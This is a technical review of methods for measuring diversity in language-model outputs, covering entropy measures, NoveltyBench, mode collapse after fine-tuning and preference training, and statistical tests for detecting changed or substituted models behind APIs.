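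The branching factor averages over steps, so it can understate the choices that matter most. Suppose a model picks one of two fixed 100-token stories at random. The entropy is $\ln 2$, which over 100 tokens gives a branching factor of only 1.007. Another model always writes the same story but picks between two synonyms at random in ten places. Its branching factor is higher, at 1.07, even though a reader would find its outputs less varied.

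Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor often falls as a text goes on, so a model with longer answers can have a lower average even if its openings are just as varied. Comparing models at the same position in the text avoids this problem. The sampling settings also need to match, since truncation removes unlikely tokens before the calculation. Many commercial services don't provide the token probabilities needed to calculate the branching factor.

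### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic entropy* was designed for questions with short factual answers, where differences in wording don't matter. McCabe and colleagues, who credit the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), describe three steps. The tester samples several answers and then groups those with the same meaning. A model does the grouping by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. Finally, the tester calculates the entropy over the groups:

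$$SE = -\sum_{s} p(s)\,\ln p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of an answer with meaning $s$. This can come from the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers or, if those aren't available, from the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers to "Where was she born?" mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Nice, the semantic entropy is 0.80, which is an effective number of 2.2 meanings.

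The main use of semantic entropy is to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. It can't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time, since the entropy is then zero. The grouping rule is also too strict for longer texts. "Paris" and "Paris, in 1921" fall into different groups because the first doesn't imply the second. Two stories are unlikely to imply each other, so ten stories will usually form ten groups and get the highest possible score, even if their plots are alike.

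Ten samples, a common choice for estimating semantic entropy, are often too few to show every meaning. McCabe and colleagues found that the ordinary estimate was too low on average. They compared it with a modified Chao–Shen correction on four sets of questions and five models, using the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. The correction had the lower mean squared error in all 20 combinations.

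They also consider estimates of the total number of meanings, one of which divides the number seen by one minus the Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability. For the 100 names, that gives 10/0.96, or 10.4, but the invented population has 46 names. The formula treats the missing 4% of probability as 4% of the names, which is right only when all names are equally common.

### Counting answers that differ for the user

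*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser rule that also suits creative writing. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot therefore count as one even if the characters have different names, while two stories about Joe and Fido would count as different if their plots differed.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. A program draws ten answers to each prompt and sorts them into groups. It compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none match. The score, $\text{distinct}_{10}$, is the number of groups.

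A classifier trained on 1,000 pairs labelled by the researchers decides whether two answers match. The paper's main text gives its accuracy on 100 other pairs as 79%, but an appendix gives 71%. Errors at this rate can change the scores a lot. If the classifier were wrong on 20% of pairs, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would form two groups on average, and ten completely different answers would form about 5.5. The scores could still rank models correctly, but a score of 5 does not reliably mean five different answers.

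### Why variety needs a quality score

A broken model can score very highly for variety. Shuffling the words of an answer creates new n-grams, and a high enough temperature produces text unlike any other output. Few automatic measures meet the standard proposed in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), which argues that a reliable measure should give no credit for scrambled word order or nonsense words.

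Zhang and colleagues therefore combine variety and quality in one score. They imagine a user who looks at an answer and then asks for another with probability $p$, which they set to 0.8. Each answer has a quality $u_i$ from 1 to 10, which a separate model assigns, but it counts only if it differs from all earlier answers:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i} \quad \text{with } w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

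Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is new and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $w_i$ is the chance that the user reaches answer $i$. Of the 20 models tested, the small Llama-3.2-1B had the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of 10, but its utility was 2.81. GPT-4o had 2.88 distinct answers and a higher utility of 3.27.

The combined score can be the same for very different sets of answers. One perfect answer repeated ten times has a utility of 2.24, and so do ten different answers that each have a quality of 2.24. A user might strongly prefer one of these sets, so it is better to report variety and quality separately as well. Another option is to remove unacceptable answers first and measure the variety of the rest, as long as the report also gives the share removed.

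### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested measures on sets of texts whose variety they controlled. In one test, paid workers wrote five responses with different content to the same text, then rephrased one of their own responses five times. A good measure should score the first set higher. Classifying the sets by their distinct-n score, with the best possible cut-off, was correct in 67% to 77% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. The best embedding-based measure was correct in 79% to 90% of cases, and human ratings in 81% to 95%.

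In the other test, models generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, not its content. They used GPT-2 and another model of that period, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

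In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people gave varied sets of responses low diversity scores if the responses were bad. They therefore asked raters to judge the quality of one response first, and then to ignore quality when rating the set's diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of each pair, and cost a third as much.

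Quality may also have influenced human ratings of diversity in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), for which three people rated sets of five stories from three training methods. One method's stories scored only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and people rated their diversity lower, relative to the other methods, than the automatic measure had. The paper suggests that bad writing lowered the diversity ratings. If so, a measure can disagree with human raters because quality affects it less.

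Recent studies often replace human raters with a language model. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) asked both people and a model which of two systems gave more diverse answers to 18 prompts. Both usually preferred the same system. The paper describes their scores as highly correlated, but the scores it reports for the 18 prompts have a correlation of only about 0.4. That is enough to support the overall result, but too weak to justify trusting the model's judgement on a single prompt.

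*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared n-gram measures, embedding measures and a model judge. They largely agreed on which generation methods gave more varied results, but agreed much less on which of ten answers to the same prompt was the most novel. The n-gram measures were already close to their maximum for sets the judge scored 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, so they could hardly separate moderately varied sets from very varied ones. Embedding distance kept rising across all five of the judge's scores.

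### Judging variety from a graph or a list

Testers can also judge variety by looking at the outputs. Reif and colleagues' graph merges similar words from different outputs into one node and draws each output as a path, so common phrases become thick lines and differences become branches. They ran three online experiments to test whether the graph helps. Participants acted as game designers and read model-written descriptions of monsters and places. Each participant was meant to use both the graph and a plain list of the same kind of outputs.

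| Task | Recruited | Analysed | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | 36 | Graph better by 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Answer questions about one set | 44 | 26 | List better by 0.057 | 0.015 to 0.098 |
| Answer questions comparing two sets | 40 | 40 | List better by 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

When comparing two sets of outputs, participants had to decide, for example, which of two hidden prompts had probably produced a given sentence. A list suits such questions because readers can check the exact text. To judge diversity from a list, readers must remember many outputs at once, and participants strongly preferred the graph for that task.

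The analysis left out 11 people from the first experiment and 18 (41%) from the second because they had not completed the task with both displays. Some had run out of time with one display. If people who found a display difficult were more likely to run out of time, the remaining participants were those who coped well with both, and the results may not hold for everyone.

Reif and colleagues scored the diversity task by assuming that the set generated at the higher temperature was more diverse. The two temperatures differed by only 0.1, so chance could easily have made the other set more varied. A higher temperature may also change little except the wording, as Tevet and Berant found and as the answers that kept naming Zeus suggest. The graph shows differences in wording especially clearly, so the experiment is good evidence that the graph helps people notice those differences, but weaker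 evidence that it helps them judge whether the ideas vary. Reif and colleagues also found the graph unreadable for long, very different texts, such as stories about Seattle generated at temperature 1.

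## How varied current models are and why training narrows them

*Mode collapse* is the concentration of outputs on a few answers when many would be acceptable. The term covers both a model that repeats itself and a group of models that all give the same answer, and either can happen without the other. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a cheese. The usual answer was cheddar, but Claude Fable 5 answered gouda in all eight of its runs, so it repeated itself without matching most other models.

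### Repetition within one model

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs and drew 50 answers to each from every model tested, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. It reports detailed results for 25 models. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers from the whole collection.

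That contrast makes the repetition look worse than it is, because two random answers usually concern different subjects. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models. They looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. So models do repeat ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two particular answers share one.

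Neither group has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models. NoveltyBench, a benchmark by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, does include human writers, and the 20 models tested gave less varied answers than those writers did. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

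### The same answers from different models

In Jiang and colleagues' data, the average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two different ideas would score near the low end of that range. They also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number would be about 22 if every model drew from the same distribution, so the models overlap but remain partly distinguishable.

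The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of 1,250 metaphors for time, in which most answers fall into either a "time is a river" region or a smaller "time is a weaver" region. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparison in each of 2,150 similar answers from the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3.3%, and there were dozens of other rare comparisons. The answers are therefore concentrated, but in one large group rather than two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it is a poor guide to metaphors in general.

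Parikh avoids embeddings by instructing models to reply in one word. The census has 95 requests of the form "Name a tree" and one for any word at all. An early version in July 2026 covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105, with about 78,000 usable answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When asked for any word, the models picked "serendipity" 46% of the time.

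The one-word instruction doesn't explain this, because oak still made up 95% of answers without it. The instruction did change some answers that are names. The most common painter was Picasso with it and Vincent van Gogh without it. Small or unusual models don't explain the result either, since answers from the 87 models from major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole group. When a model didn't give the most common answer, it usually gave the second most common one. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

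People also tend to name the same things, but less often than models do. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with published lists by American students from around 2004. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Since each model answered several times and each student only once, Parikh also gave every model a single vote in 14 categories. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The students had a slightly different task, listing as many examples as they could, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

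Models differ a good deal in how conventional their answers are. The census scores each answer by its *surprisal*, which is $-\log_2$ of its probability among all the other models' answers, so one extra bit means the answer is half as common. Average surprisal ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of the newest Claude models became less so. Of 25 models that let users turn off written reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning settings than without reasoning.

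### When the prompt states the probabilities

Nobody can say exactly how often a model should answer "oak", but a prompt can state how often each answer should appear. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for lists of hundreds of numbers in which 2 should appear 70% of the time and 1, 3 and 4 should each appear 10% of the time. They also recorded the probabilities each model gave to the four numbers at every step.

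The models followed two patterns. In a *D-model* (for "deterministic"), such as Qwen-2.5-7B or DeepSeek-v3, one number has a probability close to 1 at each step, and the list varies only because the favoured number changes from step to step. In an *E-model* (for "exploratory"), such as GPT-4o or Mistral-Small, the probabilities at each step are closer to the requested ones. A D-model's list can therefore look random even though almost every number in it had a probability close to 1. A D-model asked for one number in each of 100 separate conversations would probably return the same number nearly every time.

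Neither type of model followed the instruction well. The actual shares differed from the requested ones by an average of 11 percentage points per number for D-models and 8 for E-models. If the whole excess fell on the number 2, then 2 made up about 93% of the D-models' lists and 86% of the E-models', instead of the requested 70%. When asked for nine numbers with nearly equal shares, both types came within about 3 points per number.

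Gu and colleagues suspected that D-models track how often each number has appeared and raise the probability of any that has appeared too rarely. They found almost no correlation between a number's shortfall and the next change in its probability, so how D-models choose the next number remains unexplained. The two types are also less distinct than their names suggest. E-models were still overconfident, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave its top number an average probability of 0.90 in the first task. When asked to recommend films from a fixed list, two D-models mostly named films that weren't on it, but DeepSeek-v3 kept to the list as well as any E-model. All eight models tested are older ones, so current models may behave differently.

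### Where in training the narrowing happens

Developers first train a *base model* to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on requests paired with full answers. They usually train it further on judgements of which answers are better. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor, the effective number of choices at an average step, was typically two to five times lower after this later training. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

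The first suspected cause of this narrowing was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on predicted human preferences. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous Janus, describes how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered odd questions such as "are bugs real?" with nearly the same paragraph every time. Many tokens in these answers had probabilities above 99%. When Janus asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the model often favoured 97, while its base model spread its choices fairly evenly.

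Janus originally blamed RLHF, even in the post's title, but later added a correction because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. The observations still stand, but they are evidence that something other than RLHF can also cause mode collapse. The post also includes cases where reward training was responsible. In one anecdote, OpenAI researchers had trained a model too hard to produce positive text, and it turned every story into a wedding party.

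Some developers publish their models after each stage of training, so later researchers could measure each stage separately. The table gives results from three studies. The first three rows show effective numbers of answers, calculated from Parikh's average entropies.

| Models and measure | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, one-word answers (Parikh) | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
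| OLMo 3 7B, one-word answers (Parikh) | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, one-word answers (Parikh) | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, embedding distance between poems (Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*) | 45.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| RLHFlow models, branching factor on stories (Yang and colleagues) | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 |

In every row, the largest fall comes from fine-tuning on examples, before any preference training. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as OLMo-2 13B, for which Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 15% and preference training reduced it by 26%. A base model often continues a prompt without answering it, and these stray continuations count as variety, so the fall from fine-tuning does not only reflect lost creativity.

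Some narrowing happens as a text gets longer, independently of either stage. The branching factor usually falls over the course of a text, and this happens in base models too, even when prompted with random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. Each token a model writes seems to limit what can plausibly follow.

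### Proposed causes

The case against preference training starts with its objective. RLHF rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one it started from. If $\pi$ is the new output distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference distribution and $r$ the reward, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

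where KL measures the difference between the two distributions and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose two stories are equally probable under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 1.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second becomes $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as probable as the first. If the rewards are equal, the two stories stay equally probable, so this argument is incomplete without a reason why equally good answers would get different rewards.

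Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose that raters prefer familiar text. They model the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical, using the reference model's log-probability to measure how typical it is:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

(They also include a noise term.) Putting this into the solution above turns the bonus into an exponent:

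$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Among equally good answers, any positive $\alpha$ shifts probability toward the most likely ones, as a lower temperature would. Suppose a reference model names oak, maple and pine with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 and the probabilities become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

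The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. But the more typical answer may also have been clearer, in which case the raters were rewarding quality. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the estimate is taken as an average over 200 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ for the whole answer is about 0.003. With the same $\beta$, the exponent is then only 1.03, a very mild sharpening.

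The stages of training fit this explanation only partly. Preference training narrowed the poems a lot, from 20.8 to 10.8, but the larger fall came earlier, when no rater was choosing between answers. Developers may have introduced the raters' bias indirectly at that stage by using examples written by models that already had it. Sharpening also can't change which answer is the most probable, yet text-davinci-002's preferred numbers had little relation to those of its base model. In the census, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries, but after fine-tuning it picked the word in 14% of tries. Parikh found "serendipity" in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, including as the most frequent output of a made-up tool for generating random words. Later training reduced the word's share to 2%.

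Most of the census answers look like sharpened versions of what the base model already favoured. Parikh took about six common answers per category and checked which one each base model rated highest. The top-rated answer was also the most common answer across all the models in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Yang and colleagues suggest that later training mainly teaches a model to open its answers in certain ways, and that an opening such as "Sure" leads to predictable text the base model could already write. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers and let a small tuned model supply a single word wherever the base model's next word was uncertain. Most of these words came near the start, and the branching factor fell. This supports the idea that a few early words can determine much of the rest, but the design favours that result because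 the tuned model chose words only where the base model had the most options. Openings also can't explain why one-word answers such as "oak" vary so little, since those answers have no earlier words to narrow the choice.

### Ways to get more variety and their costs

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it works badly when one answer is much more probable than the others. For text-davinci-002, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the model had moved away from its standard answer. D-models also responded less to temperature than E-models did. Many services don't let users change the temperature. When Parikh requested temperature zero, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

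Changing the prompt is easy, but the results are mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings across 15 models and 12 topics, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify, but the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 78% of the models' answers were durian or rambutan.

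Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The idea is that a model giving its most typical response will return one particular joke when asked for a joke, but a varied set when asked for a distribution. The table shows the researchers' average diversity scores across models, where 0 means identical embeddings.

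| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but most of that gain came from asking for five answers at once. When people rated the diversity of poems and stories, most of the gain came from also asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, stories scored 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the list alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

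The basic version lowered a model judge's quality score by 4.3 points for two smaller models and by 2.7 points for two larger ones. A version that asked the model to think step by step first avoided most of that loss. The stated probabilities don't measure how likely the model is to give each answer to an ordinary request. In the paper's coffee example, a model that repeats one joke about a mugging for an ordinary request lists five other jokes, with probabilities that add up to 0.47. Still, Zhang, Yu and colleagues averaged the stated probabilities for US states over ten tries and found that the averages were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. When the model had to name one state at a time, it answered California in 95% of tries.

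Developers can also change the training. Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of preference training, and the kind that repeatedly collects new judgements on the model's latest answers reduced the variety of stories the least. Developers can also train a model to follow stated probabilities. They write prompts that specify a distribution, calculate the correct probability of every possible next token and adjust the model towards those probabilities. In open models with up to 27 billion parameters, this training also made answers to ordinary requests more varied. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B picked Wednesday about 80% of the time before the training and roughly 40% afterwards. The clearest drawback was lower accuracy on school maths problems. A few models also gave more distinct but worse answers.

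### When narrow outputs are better

For a question with one right answer, variety mostly means mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-70B on science questions. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, both answered about 78% correctly. At temperature 1 with no truncation, the base model's accuracy fell to 63.5%, while the tuned model's fell only to 75.9%. Low variety also helps with safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in 90% of samples will eventually comply with someone who keeps asking. But if a narrow model's usual answer is harmful or wrong, nearly every user will get it.

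Some of the variety that training removes is wrong answers. Phi-4 had the highest surprisal in the census, and 32% of its answers were given by no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the rest were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

Measuring how much good variety training removes would require discarding the bad answers from both the base model and the tuned one, then comparing what remains. Parikh's test comes close, because it uses about six common answers per category and nearly all of them are valid. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning raised the top answer's share of their combined probability from 44% to 58%. This narrowing is far milder than the same model's fall from 9.1 to 2.5 effective answers. But the test can't detect the loss of good answers outside the six, and the census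 suggests that some do disappear. Among the students, 14% named orange as their first fruit, but the models gave it only 3 times in 828 answers.

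## Telling whether two sets of outputs differ

A developer who rewords a prompt and gets a better answer can't tell from that answer whether the new wording helped or the second answer was better by chance. Reif and colleagues cite a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues in which people stopped revising a prompt after it worked once, or abandoned a promising one after one failure. If two prompts each succeed half the time and a developer tries each once, one will succeed and the other fail half the time, even though the prompts are equally good.

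Larger samples also differ by chance. To measure how much, the tester can draw two samples from the *same* condition and compare them exactly as planned for the two conditions. Repeating this many times shows the usual range of differences. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting changed models by comparing each original model with itself 1,000 times before comparing it with altered copies.

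A *permutation test* gives a similar baseline without any extra outputs. It pools the two samples, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of the original sizes and measures the difference again. If the conditions are the same, the labels carry no information, and the real difference should look like one from a shuffle. The *p-value* is the share of $B$ shuffles whose difference $S^{(b)}$ is at least as large as the real difference $S$:

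$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \ge S\}$$

By convention, a result is *significant* if its p-value is below 0.05. A tester who follows this rule will get a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

### Distances between sets of labelled answers

Suppose a grader sorts the answers to one request into four types, and a new system prompt changes the probability of each type as follows (the figures are invented).

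| Type of answer | Old prompt, $P$ | New prompt, $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Partial answer | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0.05 |

The simplest measure of the difference is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

In this example, the total variation distance (TV) is (0.10 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10, so the probability of any group of answer types differs by at most 0.10 between the two prompts. If an answer is equally likely to come from either prompt, someone who sees only its type can name the right prompt at most $(1+TV)/2$, or 55%, of the time.

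The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is an average of log-ratios:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence depends on the direction. From old to new it is 0.067. From new to old it is infinite, because the clarifying questions contribute 0.05 × ln(0.05/0). This makes some sense, since a single clarifying question would prove that an answer came from the new prompt. But the divergence would still be infinite if the new prompt led to such a question once in a million answers, so an infinite value doesn't show how much has changed.

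The zero often comes from a small sample. If the old prompt really produced a clarifying question 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers would contain none 37% of the time. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.5 in a related calculation. The result then depends on the number added. With 100 answers per prompt in the proportions above, adding 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.10 from new to old, and adding 0.05 gives 0.20.

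The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$, which is zero only where both are:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \frac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

In the example it is 0.022. Its maximum is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, for two distributions with no answers in common.

All of these distances need to be compared with the distance between two samples produced under the same conditions. Two samples of 100 answers from the old prompt have an average total variation distance of about 0.065. With 20 answers each, the average is about 0.14, which is more than the true distance between the old and new prompts.

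### Tests for whole texts

Sorting answers into types hides any difference that the types don't capture. An alternative, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The tester labels each output with its condition, shuffles the outputs, sets some aside and trains the classifier on the rest. The test result is the classifier's accuracy on the outputs set aside. If the conditions are the same, each guess has a probability of one half of being correct, so the number of correct guesses out of $n$ follows a binomial distribution. With 116 correct guesses out of 200, the p-value is about 0.014.

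This method can detect any difference the classifier can learn, including ones nobody thought to measure. The outputs it classifies most confidently also show where the sets differ, and a model can propose descriptions of the difference. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained to recognise texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences were largely in word choice, but they remained after another model rewrote or translated the texts.

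High accuracy doesn't mean that the difference matters, since a new greeting at the start of every answer would be enough to produce it. Both conditions also need the same prompts, or the classifier may learn to recognise the topics instead. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the outputs used for training can't count towards the result, which makes the method unsuitable for small samples. If the best possible accuracy is 55%, as in the example above, the tester needs about 620 held-out outputs, plus the training set, for a *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the difference is real.

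A *kernel two-sample test* needs no training. It starts from a *kernel* $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two texts, and computes the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). In the form used by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, it is

$$MMD(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent outputs from $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent outputs from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarities within each condition, and the last is twice the average similarity between conditions. If the conditions are the same, everything cancels.

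Suppose one prompt returns "A boy finds a lost dog" and "A boy saves a lost dog", and another returns "A girl finds a lost key" and "A girl saves a lost key". If similarity is the share of positions with the same word, it is 5/6 within each pair. Between the pairs it is 4/6 or 3/6, with an average of 3.5/6. The MMD is therefore 5/6 + 5/6 − 7/6 = 0.5. This is only weak evidence of a difference, because a permutation test has just three ways to divide the four texts into two pairs. The other two give an MMD of 0 and −0.5, so the real division has the largest value and a p-value of 1/3, the lowest possible with two texts per prompt.

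The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues mainly used a kernel like the one in the example, which counts the positions where two texts have the same token. With this kernel, the test compares only how common each token is at each position. Suppose one model writes about a boy with a dog or a girl with a key, and another writes about a boy with a key or a girl with a dog, each equally often. The MMD is then zero. A kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others can in principle detect any difference, but it is useless for long outputs because they almost never repeat.

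*MAUVE*, by Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), returns to distances between categories but creates the categories automatically. It computes an embedding for every text, clusters the two sets together and compares the share of each set in each cluster. To avoid infinite values, it uses the mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. Each $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve,

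$$\big(e^{-c\,KL(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,KL(P\|R_\lambda)}\big),$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, and the score is the area under the curve. The JS divergence uses the same two KL terms at $\lambda = 1/2$. A score of 1 means that the cluster shares are identical.

Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to compare machine text with human text, and used 5,000 generated texts per setting in their experiments. One coordinate of the MAUVE curve falls when the model writes things that people wouldn't, such as endless repetition, and the other falls when it fails to write things that people would. In a comparison of two versions of a model, the first coordinate falls when the new version produces new kinds of output, and the second falls when it loses old kinds. MAUVE can miss changes within a cluster of texts, including a rare harmful answer grouped with ordinary ones. Two samples from the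 same model will usually score below 1, so a score below 1 isn't enough to show that two models differ, but a tester can use the score as the measure of difference in a permutation test.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

Many programs use a model through an *API*, an interface that accepts requests and returns text. The user can't see which model produced the text, and a provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or a *quantized* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

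Gao and colleagues treated this as a comparison of two sets of outputs. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt on each side, their MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies of five models. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed a lot; Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, for example, was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded the company.

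More recently, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found larger discrepancies at unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, they identified 17 such services, whose endpoints appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed a check designed to recognise the model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that the cause can't be determined from a drop in accuracy alone, since it might be another model or an unstable service.

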